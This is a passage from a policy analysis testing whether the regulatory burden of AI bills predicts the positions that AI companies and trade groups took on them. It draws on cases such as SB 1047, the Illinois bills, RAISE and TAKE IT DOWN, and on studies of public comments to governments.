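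But the strictest bill came first. By 2026 OpenAI's models were far more capable, and some regulation probably seemed harder to avoid. OpenAI might have taken the same positions in the same order because it gradually became more worried about its models or more resigned to regulation. Its response to a strict bill in 2026 would help to settle this. SB 3261 was such a bill, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have taken a public position on it.

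The timing problem doesn't affect OpenAI's two Illinois positions, but burden explains them less well. Within about five weeks, the company backed a bill that would have removed most of its liability for a catastrophe and endorsed another that added yearly audits. The burden of both bills may have been low enough for OpenAI to accept.

### Three Illinois bills in one spring

If burden alone decided companies' positions, OpenAI and Anthropic would both have liked SB 3444 best and SB 3261 least. But Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and backed the other two bills. In April the two companies took opposite sides on SB 3444's shield, which would have protected both. The legislature, date and text were the same, so the difference must lie in the companies.

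This is the best evidence against the claim that burden alone predicts position, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic differed because of its view of liability or its rivalry with OpenAI.

### One bill before and after an amendment

The best-controlled comparisons involve a single bill whose burden changed. Anthropic opposed SB 1047 in July 2024 and mildly favoured it 29 days later, after Wiener amended it. CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the trade group's review of that year's state bills, describes a similar case. CCIA opposed a New Hampshire chatbot bill that would have let people sue companies, then worked with legislators to remove that right and testified in favour of the amendments.

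In both cases the harm and the organisation stayed the same, and the organisation's position moved in the direction the burden claim predicts. This shows that burden matters, but not that it matters most, because anyone who dislikes part of a bill will like the bill better without that part, whatever their reasons. CCIA also doesn't say that it supported the amended bill as a whole.

### Trade groups and their members

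Trade groups' positions follow a simpler pattern than companies' positions. The trade groups in the table opposed every frontier bill on which they took a position, including SB 53 and SB 315, which OpenAI or Anthropic accepted. But TechNet and SIIA backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

CCIA argues that deepfake laws should "target the individual bad actors" and complains that many of them place liability on developers and companies instead. It also argues that liability should fall on the party best placed to prevent the harm, which is close to Calabresi's principle. But in the same passage it says that developers should not be liable for users' harmful actions. Those two rules conflict whenever the developer is best placed to prevent the harm, as it often is with weapons. In a December 2026 statement on a new report about state AI laws, CCIA (2026) still wanted laws to hold "appropriate actors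 accountable".

It is unclear whether these groups speak for their members. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress told Pluribus News that member companies don't get a vote on the groups' positions. YouTube supported NO FAKES although NetChoice opposed it, which is consistent with that. But *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), a comparison of companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale AI risks, treats groups partly as their members' representatives. It says Meta opposed the RAISE Act through CCIA, the AI Alliance and Tech:NYC.

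If that is right, counting only what companies say in their own names understates their opposition. Counting Meta as an opponent of the June version of the RAISE Act would add one more case in which burden correctly predicts position. But treating every trade group position as its members' position would go too far, because it would make Google both a supporter and an opponent of NO FAKES.

### Studies of what companies want

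Nobody seems to have published a study that scores AI bills by their burden and compares the scores with companies' positions. The closest studies measure what companies say to governments in general.

*AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analysed 505 responses to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI rules. Respondents rated their concerns about AI and the importance of mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and clear liability rules, from 1 to 5. After statistical adjustment, businesses averaged 3.92 for concern and 4.18 for the importance of requirements, while non-governmental organisations averaged 4.60 and 4.72. Businesses were less concerned and wanted laxer rules, but they still favoured fairly strict ones.

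Technology firms and their associations were about 0.4 points less concerned than other businesses, though the difference was only marginally significant. They wanted rules about as strict as other businesses did (4.06 against 4.22, a gap that could easily be chance). This counts somewhat against the claim that burden predicts position, because firms that build AI would presumably bear more of the cost than a retailer that buys it. But there were only about 50 technology respondents, and the questions named no penalties, so a company could rate "clear liability rules" as very important and still oppose a bill that contains them.

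Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, studied the 10,068 comments the White House received on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. They used a language model to sort the comments by type of organisation and general outlook, such as wanting faster development or prioritising safety, and read 45 submissions closely. The technology industry broadly wanted light regulation, but it was "far from monolithic". Anthropic was the notable exception on safety, arguing that developers like itself should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks. IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory outside audits.

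These results match the count above, where Anthropic often departs from what burden predicts. The method has limits. In a trial, a second language model agreed with the first on only about 85% of the outlook labels. The commenters were also answering an open question, so none of them had to accept or reject a particular burden.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests about AI and used a language model to extract the sources cited. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than those from universities, governments and civil society groups. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators by flooding public comments with technical information. They didn't measure whether the companies supported or opposed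 anything.

### Weaknesses of the test

The table covers only 16 laws and proposals, which are far from a random sample. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, analysed 1,804 AI bills from 2023 to April 2025 and found almost 500 state bills on generative AI alone. Most of the 16 are famous, some because companies fought them. SB 1047's recorded opponents outnumbered its supporters by three to one, according to LexisNexis' *Fight Over AI Bill in CA, Skyrocketing Bitcoin ATM Fraud, More*. A bill that put a heavy burden on companies but that they quietly accepted would have attracted less attention, and so would one that lobbyists stopped early in committee.

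Legislators also change bills in response to companies, so the burden is partly a result of the companies' positions. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the shift from liability to transparency after SB 1047 partly to the controversy over that bill. According to Pluribus News, California legislators lowered the fines in a bill on social media's harms to children, and their amendments closely followed Meta's recommendations. Companies may even supply the first draft. Pham and colleagues found that several state bills shared text with a model bill that the software company Workday had reportedly written and promoted.

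Influence can start before a bill exists. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied a Senate subcommittee's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 and found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Legislators who learn what is feasible from the companies they plan to regulate may never propose the heaviest duties. Scoring each version of a bill separately accounts for late amendments but not for influence on the first draft.

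Public positions may also differ from private ones. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) reports that Google registered to lobby on 17 California bills that year but publicly stated its position on only one. Google also paid groups such as CalChamber to influence legislators on its behalf. In New York, Alphabet and Meta focused their lobbying money on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Google isn't known to have taken a position on that bill in its own name.

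Lobbying disclosures only partly fill this gap. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 3,570 lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2020. Federal disclosure forms show which issues and bills a lobbyist worked on and how much the client spent, but not which side the client took.

Platforms and model developers are often the same firm, so it is hard to know which part of a company decided its position. Companies that only build models might offer a cleaner test. The TAKE IT DOWN Act required almost nothing of OpenAI or Anthropic, yet neither is on the Senate Commerce Committee's list of supporters, while Meta and Google, which had to build or maintain removal systems, are. The burden explanation fits this, because it predicts that companies will either support a light law or not object to it. But that prediction is loose, and it doesn't account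 for the public already blaming platforms for the images, which is probably the main reason they spoke up.

Finally, opposing a bill for victims of sexual abuse is more embarrassing for a company than opposing one about disasters that haven't happened. Nearly all the deepfake laws that companies backed put little burden on them, and nearly all the burdensome bills they openly fought were about frontier AI, so the effects of burden and embarrassment are hard to separate.

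Bills on chatbots and children are somewhat useful for this comparison, because they protect sympathetic victims and place the burden on AI companies. In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have restricted the chatbots that children could use. Trade groups openly opposed it. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reports that TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on advertisements warning that the bill would "slam the brakes" on innovation. CCIA signed a letter against the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. So sympathetic victims don't silence the industry when the burden is heavy, although they may encourage companies to leave public opposition to trade groups.

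Companies may also support a law because they hope it will hurt smaller competitors, but their positions alone can't show whether they do. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from a group that represents start-ups, says that the template shared by California, New York and Illinois "may suit the largest developers but should worry everyone else". Anthropic and OpenAI could afford SB 315's audits whether or not they hoped the costs would hurt competitors.

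A better test would start from a complete list of AI bills, score each version from its text, and only then look up who supported it. Some of the data may already exist. *CHORUS* is a public dataset of the positions that interest groups declared on individual bills in 17 states, taken from lobbying and testimony records. Kim (2025) used language models and other machine-learning methods to estimate interest groups' positions on bills in Congress from 2009 to early 2023, including undeclared ones. Neither project was designed for AI bills, and most of the laws in the table are too recent for Kim's data. But a researcher could use the same methods on the hundreds of AI bills that never made the news.
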